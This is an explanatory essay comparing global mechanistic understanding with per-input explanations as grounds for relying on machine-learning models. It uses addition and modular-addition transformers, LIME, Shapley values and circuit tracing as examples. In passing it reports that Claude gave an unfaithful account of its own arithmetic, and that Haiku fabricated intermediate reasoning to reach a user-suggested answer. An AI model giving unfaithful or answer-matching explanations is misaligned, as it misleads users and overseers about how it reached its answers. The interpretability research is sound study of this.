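# Understanding a Model's Algorithm or Explaining Its Single Answers: Which Justifies Relying on It for New Inputs

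## What relying on an answer to a new input requires

A machine-learning model is a program whose developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. The examples come from a source with its own regularities, such as daylight photographs or one hospital's patient records. Statisticians treat this source as a probability distribution over possible inputs, called the model's training distribution. A new input from that distribution is familiar, or in-distribution, even if it never occurred in training. An input that differs systematically from those in the training distribution is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, such as a photograph from a night camera or a record from a hospital whose staff fill in the forms differently.

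To rely on a model is to act on its output without checking that output independently, as a bookkeeper does when copying a model's total onto an invoice without adding up the column again. Two kinds of understanding might justify skipping this check. Global mechanism understanding is knowledge of the algorithm that the trained model carries out over a whole set of inputs. A per-input explanation is an account of why the model gave one particular output. Researchers in explainable AI make the same distinction, usually calling the two kinds "global" and "local". *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) describes global methods as attempts to capture a model's overall decision logic, and local methods as explanations of the prediction for one input or a small neighbourhood around it.

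Anyone who understands the whole algorithm of a very small model can also explain every prediction it makes. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree, a branching chart of questions, that is small enough for a person to understand in full. Large neural networks are too complex to understand this way, so a person may be able to explain one prediction without understanding the algorithm.

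### Why a test score does not settle it

The obvious alternative to understanding a model is to test it. Suppose someone trains a network to add, gives it 500 random two-digit sums, and finds every answer right. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 500 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)<sup>500</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.006, so with 95% confidence the error rate is at most 0.6%. More generally, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

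The bound holds for further sums from the same source as the 500. It does not cover three-digit sums, and more testing of the same kind would not change that. A tester could remove every doubt about two-digit sums by trying all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. But a network that had stored a table of those answers and a network that adds column by column would both pass, so two-digit tests could not distinguish them.

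*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) reports a real version of this example. Shintani trained a very small language model on all 10,000 two-digit sums, written in the form 49+07=056, and it then got 92.0% of such sums exactly right. When the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. On genuine three-digit sums in which no carry enters the hundreds column, accuracy was 0.02%. The two-digit sums already contain every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so the model did not lack basic addition facts.

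The usual test on a randomly held-out fifth of the data would not have revealed the problem. Shintani built a simple baseline that reconstructs answers from the digit combinations in the training data. It scored 100% on a random fifth of the two-digit sums, but 0% when the held-out sums were ones with sustained chains of carries. A random split mostly measures whether the training data contained the pieces needed to build the answers.

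The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) distinguishes what a model predicts from how it arrives at the prediction. A car classifier, for example, might respond to the car's body or to the highway behind it. If nearly all the cars in the data are on highways, the classifier can score well in training and on familiar test images using either cue, but only the car's body remains a reliable cue when the scene changes. Deciding whether to rely on a model for unfamiliar inputs therefore requires some information about how it arrives at its predictions.

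### Two arguments for relying on the next answer

That information can enter in two ways. The global argument runs:

1. **Mechanism.** The model runs algorithm A throughout a domain D.
2. **Soundness.** A gives the right answer for every input in D.
3. **Membership.** This input lies in D.

The model's answer to this input is therefore correct. D must lie within the algorithm's domain of soundness, which is the set of inputs it answers correctly.

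The per-input argument is shorter:

1. **Cause.** The explanation names what produced this output.
2. **Adequacy.** That cause is a good reason for this answer.

So relying on this answer is justified. This conclusion is weaker than the global argument's, because a good reason can still lead to a wrong answer. A doctor who infers flu from the right symptoms is sometimes mistaken. The per-input argument is as strong as the global one only if a "good reason" is one that guarantees the answer, and few explanations outside mathematics meet that standard. But the per-input argument requires no claim about any other input, while the global argument requires a claim about all of D, which someone has to establish before the new input arrives.

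If either argument has a false premise, that argument does not justify relying on the answer, though the answer may still be right by luck or for some other reason.

### The global argument on an adder

For addition, people have come close to establishing all three premises. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small networks on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and worked out how the accurate ones add. These networks write the answer from left to right, so they have to work out the carries before producing the first digit. To do this, the algorithm sorts the columns into three classes. A column whose two digits sum to 8 or less never passes on a carry, one that sums to 10 or more always does, and one that sums to exactly 9 does only if it receives a carry from the column on its right. The units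 column receives no carry, so its own digits determine whether it passes one on, and every column that sums to 9 can be settled from the columns to its right. In 555+448, the units produce a carry (5+8=13) and the tens and hundreds both sum to 9 and pass it along, so the answer, 1003, starts with a 1.

Soundness then follows from arithmetic, because the three cases cover every column and so the algorithm is right for numbers of any length. Mechanism is an empirical claim about particular networks, and the evidence for it can be stronger or weaker. Quirke and colleagues found 29 of the 46 networks to be wrong on fewer than 10 questions in a million, and in all 27 of those that handle addition, an automated search located the parts that the algorithm requires. They checked those parts by ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see what its behaviour depends on. In one five-digit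 network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy, while a random set of 48 components retained none. A harsher form of ablation left 62%. These results are strong evidence that the mapped parts account for most of the network's accuracy, but the accuracy lost shows that the map is incomplete.

A second tool for the mechanism premise is the probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an output. A probe might read whether the tens column carries, and researchers have used probes to find the board position inside Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it takes an intervention such as ablation to show that the output depends on it.

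Each premise can fail separately. Take mechanism first. Anyone who watched Shintani's network get two-digit sums right might suppose that it adds column by column. Column addition is sound, and 241+320 is plainly a three-digit sum, so the other two premises hold. But in a two-digit sum the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens carry. Shintani found that even after extra training had made the three-digit layout familiar, the network still treated the hundreds place as this kind of carry flag. Specially chosen three-digit examples reversed the preference for the flag digit over the true digit, and the same quantity of repeated old examples did not. (The evidence is from outputs and attention patterns; Shintani did not trace the full circuit in the weights.)

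For an earlier adder, the mechanism premise was true but the soundness premise was false. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analysed a one-layer network and found that it computes a middle digit of the answer from just three neighbouring columns, so a carry that starts further to the right cannot reach that digit. They predicted from this that the network would do badly on sums like 445+555, where a carry has to cascade through several columns, and experiments confirmed it. On 555+446, Quirke and colleagues report, the network gives 0901 instead of 1001. Someone who knew exactly what the network computes, and assumed that this was addition, would still have relied on a wrong answer.

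Shrinking D solves this problem. If D contains only sums in which no carry has to cross more than one column whose digits add up to nine, the one-layer algorithm is sound on D, and 555+446 falls outside it. The same mistake can therefore count against either premise, soundness or membership, depending on how broadly D is defined. A smaller D makes soundness easier to defend but makes it more important to check that each new input belongs to D. For sums, this check only requires looking at the digits.

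The membership premise concerns whether an input lies in the domain of soundness, D, which need not have the same limits as the training data. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that when models trained on shorter additions were given 20-digit sums, almost all the failures involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. Length alone therefore did not separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained only on addition (with the digits reversed) failed on sums longer than those in training, but networks also trained on longer examples of related tasks often succeeded on longer sums. Results varied noticeably between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

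### The per-input argument on an adder

Suppose a model answers 95 to 36+59 and explains that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, wrote the 5, carried the 1, and added 3+5+1 to get 9. The explanation is adequate, since it correctly derives the answer. The weak point is the cause premise. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude computed this sum. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. Both the answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were correct, so a user could not have detected the mismatch from what Claude wrote.

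Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) adopts the common wording, that a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction, and quotes an acknowledgement that the field has no agreed formal definition. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The story about carrying the 1 is highly plausible but unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can directly observe a large model's reasoning. One proxy, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related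 inputs. To count as faithful by that standard, the carrying story would have to help someone predict how Claude handles other sums.

Adequacy can fail even when the explanation is faithful. A true account of the carry-flag network's answer to 241+320 would be that the hundreds digit is 0 because no carry came from the tens. A reader who knows arithmetic can see that this is a bad reason and reject the answer without knowing anything else about the network. For 49+30, the same cause is a good reason, because the hundreds digit is just the carry. Adequacy therefore depends on both the cause and the input, so someone has to judge it for each input. That person also needs independent knowledge of the subject, which is easy to get for sums.

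### Where the distinction comes from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. Their main example was a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its accuracy was 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on a new collection of religious and atheist websites. Explanations of single predictions showed that it did worse on the websites because it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class. The researchers also deliberately trained a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, and it classified a husky as a wolf because of the snow in the picture. An explanation that points to the snow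 satisfies the cause premise and makes it obvious that adequacy fails.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. It explains the prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that input. To help people decide whether to trust the whole model, they proposed showing a varied selection of these explanations. They noted that a description that is accurate near one input may be inaccurate elsewhere. A collection of explained cases can expose a bad model, as it did with the newsgroups, but it supports the mechanism premise only if it represents all of D, including the parts nobody sampled.

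Kathleen Creel (2020) argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that transparency about individual predictions and transparency about the whole model are both reasonable aims, but neither can replace the other. Creel divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the program's code implements that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data it used. Any of the three can be present without the others. For instance, a person can trace how every artificial neuron in a small neural network responds to an image and still not know what rule the network has learned.

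These kinds of transparency do not correspond one-to-one with the two arguments. The global argument requires functional transparency and usually some structural transparency, as evidence that the network does run algorithm A. Creel counts LIME, which explains single answers, as a partial form of functional transparency rather than run transparency, because it describes the part of the decision rule that matters for one case and contains no information about what the machine physically did. Run transparency covers errors that arise in the hardware while the algorithm and code stay the same. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data. An adder with a sound and fully mapped algorithm could give a wrong total for the same reason, so the mechanism premise has to cover the machine that produced the answer as well as the network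 that someone studied.

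## The case for knowing the algorithm and where it is sound

Understanding a model's algorithm is attractive mainly because one study covers every input in the domain. For each new input, we only have to check that it belongs to that domain. The same study can also reveal failures in advance, as Quirke and Barez's did for sums with long chains of carries.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make this case for AI safety in general. They describe most research on explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop separate methods, such as LIME, for separate questions. They accept that these methods do their own jobs well, but argue that together the results do not explain how the trained network turns inputs into outputs, so nobody can use them to predict what it will do in a new setting. Testing cannot fill this gap,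 because there are usually far too many possible inputs to try. They conclude that safety requires a "holistic" explanation, one that shows what the system's parts do and how they work together. They avoid the word "global" because the literature also applies it to much thinner summaries. One example is a plot of how the output changes on average with one feature, which would not establish the mechanism premise.

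Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. An explanation of the single answer would highlight the label, which is enough for a person to reject the answer but doesn't explain why the label outweighs the apple. Researchers traced the error to neurons in the model that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about those neurons can expect similar errors with other objects that have writing on them. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport used a scanner with the same weakness to look for weapons.

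The CLIP finding concerns only some of the model's neurons, so it is far from a holistic explanation. It was still enough to predict a failure, because one bad mechanism can spoil an answer even if the rest of the network works well. Showing that an answer is right takes much more, since any unexamined part might spoil it. In the most detailed study that Kästner and Crook describe, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how about 50,000 parameters in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, combine to detect curves. They then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence about how the network detects curves, but it does not show that InceptionV1 will label a given photograph correctly.

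Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) defend the same goal in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, and Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They argue that a finite set of tests cannot capture behaviour that appears only in unforeseen circumstances, and that predicting such behaviour without looking inside the model is difficult and arguably impossible. They also hope to show that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. A weaker version would be to identify every component and show that none relates to biological weapons. Because the list of components would have to be complete, they say the strong version needs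 substantial progress in taking networks apart and describing the pieces.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that researchers in this field should base belief in a model on the explanation contained in its own computations. People who know only a model's inputs and outputs can believe it only on external grounds, such as its track record, as they would an oracle. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation is faithful only if it matches the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer, over a stated set of inputs. This standard is stricter than matching outputs, and it matters for unfamiliar inputs because two explanations that agree on every answer so far may disagree on the next one.

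Supporters of this position disagree about how much certainty it can provide. The most ambitious goal is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a desired property on every input in a given set. Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that this was well beyond the field's reach for large, general models. Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the best-known example in the field, doubts that interpretability should aim for it at all. In the 2024 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda described interpretability as a source of additional evidence. Nanda expects large models to contain an enormous number of heuristics, so explaining 99.9% of a model's performance would mean dealing with a long tail of odd cases.

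### Addition modulo 113

Nanda's example is a small network that does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Clocks add hours this way with 12 as the fixed number, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With 113, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on this task. A one-layer transformer is a very small version of the kind of network behind modern language models. This one takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

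The network's algorithm treats addition as rotation. Each number a has a position on a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered from 0. For a frequency k, that position is mark k × a, counting round the circle as many times as necessary. The network represents the position by its two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It uses five such circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.

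Because the network has coordinates and not angles, it has to combine them with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity turns the result into a score for each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network's output weights can store them, and this last step is only a weighted sum.

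To compute 100 + 50 on the circle with k = 14, the model first places each number. Since 14 × 100 = 1,400, which is 12 full turns and 44 marks, 100 is at mark 44, with coordinates (−0.768, 0.640). Likewise, 50 is at mark 22, with coordinates (0.341, 0.940). The first identity gives (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864, and the second gives (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504. These are the coordinates of mark 66. The number 37 is also at mark 66, because 14 × 37 = 518, which is four full turns and 66 marks. The score for 37 is therefore (−0.864)² + (−0.504)² = 1.

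A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle w(a+b−c) equals k(a+b−c)/113 turns, so its cosine is 1 only when 113 divides k(a+b−c). Since 113 is prime and does not divide k, it must then divide a+b−c, which is true only for the correct c. Every other candidate scores less than 1 on every circle.

But on a single circle, the correct answer can score only slightly higher than a wrong one. With k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because it is eight more than the correct answer, 37, and 14 × 8 = 112 is one mark short of a full turn. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from all five circles. The table shows the calculation for 100+50, assuming the five circles count equally. The wrong answers with the highest total scores are 53 and 21.

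| k | Mark for 100 | Mark for 50 | Mark for the sum | Score of 37 | Score of 38 | Score of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 22 | 66 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 110 | 55 | 52 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 32 | 16 | 48 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 19 | 66 | 85 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | | | | 5 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

### The evidence that the network works this way

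The first clue was that almost everything in the network varied periodically with the input numbers. The network could have used 56 distinct frequencies to represent numbers, but only six had any real strength. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of those six.

Nanda and colleagues then looked at the weights that turn the activity of the network's 512 neurons into scores. Cosines and sines at the five frequencies reproduced these weights with an error under 0.55%. The signals that these weights pick up from the neurons should be cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and these two functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the signals' variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the final scores across all pairs and candidate answers.

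These are correlations, so the researchers also intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss, which is near zero when the network gives almost all its confidence to the right answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five frequencies lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers removed the algorithm's ten signals from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal confidence.

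During training, the network's score on its training examples was a poor guide to how it would do on new ones. The network soon got all its training pairs right but failed on most others, because it had memorised the training pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circle algorithm had been forming since about pass 1,400, long before any test score changed. They detected this by measuring how well earlier versions of the network did using only the five frequencies, which they first had to identify from the finished network.

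### What the example certifies

Soundness is the most secure of the three premises. The argument about whole turns proves that the five-cosine formula ranks the right answer first for every pair, whatever positive weights the five circles have. Membership is easy to check, since the network has entries only for the numbers from 0 to 112. The user must also want the remainder. For 100 and 50 the remainder is 37, which is the wrong answer for someone who wants the ordinary sum.

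The premise about the mechanism is only approximately true. The formula leaves 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained, and 79 of the 512 neurons did not closely fit a single frequency. The 5% is an average, so for some pair the unexplained part could still raise a wrong answer's score above the right one's. Testing every pair rules this out. The network's average loss on the roughly 8,900 pairs outside its training set was 0.00000024. A single wrong answer among them would have raised that average to at least about 0.00008, over 300 times as much, so there were no wrong answers.

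Exhaustive testing therefore establishes that this one network, with these weights, gives the right remainder for every pair of numbers from 0 to 112. This requires no knowledge of circles. Knowing the algorithm explains why training on 3,830 pairs was enough for the network to get the others right, and would have let someone predict that result before running the tests. For most tasks nobody can test every input, so the case for relying on the model would depend on the mechanism alone, and someone would have to show that the unexplained part of the network can never change an answer. Researchers have proved bounds of this kind for a few toy models, with great difficulty.

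Nanda and colleagues also report that the analysis took a lot of manual work, even for a network this small. Kästner and Crook expect the objection that such studies cannot keep up with new models. One of their replies is that findings may transfer from one model to another. They cite a principle from Cao and Yamins that implies that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar ways of working.

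### Equal accuracy, different algorithms

Five months after the modular addition result, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that it did not transfer even to very similar networks. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each position in the input receives. Another always gave every position equal weight. Both networks got every answer right and placed numbers on circles. The researchers concluded that the network with ordinary attention ran the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, while the equal-weight network ran a different one. They named the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza.

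The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the halfway points of 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all lie on the line joining 2 and 8. Each pair adds up to 4 on a clock, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their halfway point is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

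Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The Pizza's score for a candidate is the Clock's score, cos(w(a+b−c)), multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite positions. One of the fixed-attention network's three main circles had k = 17, where numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite and the multiplier is 0.03. For the same numbers, the multiplier is 0.53 on the circle with k = 3 and 0.34 on the one with k = 44, so the circles compensate for each other's weak spots.

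Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing circles from the networks. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention still got everything right. When they isolated each circle of the fixed-attention network in turn, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

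Suppose someone assumed that the fixed-attention network ran the Clock. Every answer they accepted from it would be right, since the full network makes no mistakes. But if they then compressed it to save memory, they would have no reason to expect its errors to fall on nearly opposite numbers.

Small changes in design could change which algorithm a network learned. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza and those with strong attention the Clock, and the switching point depended on the network's width. Many networks learned neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34.31% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future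 study.

These results weaken the hope of transfer, but they do not refute the principle that Kästner and Crook cite. That principle applies to complex tasks, whereas modular addition is easy and may have many good solutions.

### What later work changed

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one procedure that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to that theorem, for example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The researchers argue that each group of neurons with the same frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and that the right answer is the one on which the groups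 agree. The narrowing is approximate, because the frequencies need not divide the modulus exactly.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. In the first layer of neurons, both networks had the same disc-shaped arrangement. They conclude that the Clock arrangement, in which attention has already placed a+b on a circle, is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

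If they are right, part of the earlier account was wrong about the intermediate steps, even though the network had done well on its ablation tests. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, the account would be less faithful than it had seemed. The dispute is about how the network combines the two inputs before it computes the final scores. It doesn't affect the soundness proof, which uses only the cosines in those scores.

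The new account makes transfer more plausible within this task, but networks still differ in some ways. In most of the designs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied, neurons respond most strongly when the two inputs are close together on the circle. One design, which receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together, responds about equally to all pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also note that their work covers only modular addition. An earlier attempt to extend the modular addition result to other tasks had failed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied whether networks learn the same algorithm across related tasks, including combining reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues recount that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

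Theoretical work helps explain why similar networks can differ. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron's random starting weights determine its final frequency, so two runs of the same training procedure can produce different sets of circles. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own does not always settle on a single frequency.

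In one case, the finding also transferred to a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports the same kind of circuit in that model, where one neuron's responses to all pairs of numbers matched the theoretical pattern for frequency 11 almost perfectly. Earlier studies supplied the pattern to look for, but the evidence that this model uses it came from measuring its own neurons.

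## The case for explaining each answer as it is given

People act on a model's answers one at a time. A doctor using a model's diagnosis of one patient needs that diagnosis to be right, and mistakes the model would make about other patients do not affect the decision. According to the per-input argument, the doctor needs only a good reason for this diagnosis, whereas nobody has shown that a large language model's algorithm is sound for a whole domain of patients.

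Someone who has studied a model on familiar inputs has to argue that its behaviour will carry over to an unfamiliar one, whereas an explanation of the model's answer to the unfamiliar input describes what the model did with that input.

A large model may also be much simpler on one input than as a whole. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, built from 30 million components. On average, only 235 of these are active for each token (a word or piece of a word), so someone who wants to explain a single answer can start with those.

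The same model can reach one answer by a sound method and another by an unsound one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced two calculations in Haiku's written reasoning. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and worked it out from the square root of 64. In the other, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute, and then had to multiply that cosine by 5. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4, so the model worked backwards and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning about the cosine ended at the new suggestion, while the square root stayed the same. Tracing each answer revealed this difference, which a general judgment of Haiku's arithmetic would miss.

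Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards explaining single cases. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but over the past year has turned to more immediate safety work. This includes investigating incidents in which a model did something unwanted, often to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. These investigations show that single explanations are useful, but they start after the model has acted, and a person deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the explanation sooner.

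### Explanations from outside the model

The best-known early methods treat the model as a sealed box. They change the input and record how the output changes. LIME, with which Ribeiro and colleagues exposed the newsgroup classifier's dependence on "Posting", looks for a simple model g that imitates the full model f near the input x. It chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g)

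Here L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For text, g is a weighted sum over words, and Ω rules out any g that uses more than a fixed number of them. To calculate L, LIME deletes random words from the text many times and runs the model on each variant z. Then it adds up the squared errors:

L = Σ π<sub>x</sub>(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π<sub>x</sub>(z) is larger for variants closer to the original text, so g has to be most accurate on those. With 5,000 variants, explaining one answer took a laptop under three seconds for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

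In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge of flu. They also mention a real medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data could do very well on held-out records, but an explanation listing the ID number as a cause would immediately reveal the problem. However, LIME can only identify causes that it can remove from the input. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, hiding patches of the photograph will not reveal this.

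Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the input's features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a group among its members, and Lundberg and Lee made them popular for explaining predictions in 2017 with a method called SHAP. The value for feature i, out of a set N of n features, is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

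In this formula, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and the others have a baseline value, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the features in S come before i and the rest come after. φ<sub>i</sub> is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders.

Suppose that a model gives a 10% probability of flu to patients with neither fever nor cough, 40% to those with only fever, 20% to those with only cough, and 80% to those with both. With two features, there are two orders, and each fraction is ½. For a patient with both symptoms:

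- fever: ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 20) = 45 points
- cough: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 25 points

The two values add up to 70 points, which is the rise from 10% to 80%. But a second model, with outputs of 10%, 55%, 35% and 80%, would give the same two values for this patient. If the next patient has only a fever, the first model's answer is 40% and the second's is 55%. The values correctly account for one output but don't determine what the model will do with the next patient.

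Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin addressed this problem in 2018 with a method called Anchors. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies and that is almost enough on its own to fix the model's output. If a classifier rates the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor might be that the review contains both "not" and "bad". Two numbers describe an anchor A for an input x:

- precision = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A), the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as x
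- coverage = P(z satisfies A), the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule

If 40 of 1,000 sampled reviews contain both words, and the classifier rates 39 of those 40 positive, the anchor's precision is 97.5% and its coverage is 4%. The method searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with precision above a chosen threshold, such as 95%.

An anchor therefore lies between a per-input explanation and global understanding. It explains one output, but it also states a small domain, and anyone can check whether a new input belongs to it. Within that domain, the anchor only predicts that the model will repeat its answer, so showing that the answer is sound needs a separate argument. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier might have had a precise anchor of "snow in the picture" and still have mistaken huskies in the snow for wolves. An anchor's precision is also estimated from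 sampled inputs, so, like a test score, it may not hold for new inputs from a different source.

These methods are still common for models that work on tables of data. They are less informative about language models because they do not show intermediate steps. For 36+59, they would show that the answer depends on all four digits, which is true of every correct way of adding.

A language model's written reasoning contains intermediate steps, but they can differ from the steps the model actually took, as Haiku's account of carrying the 1 shows. Some steps may also be missing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who want the steps behind an answer therefore increasingly trace them inside the model.

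### Tracing one answer inside a language model

Ameisen and colleagues' method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. A language model consists mainly of neurons, which process information at each token, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a large set of substitute components, called features, to reproduce the neurons' combined output. The training penalises activity, so few features are active at once. People can often label a feature from the texts that activate it.

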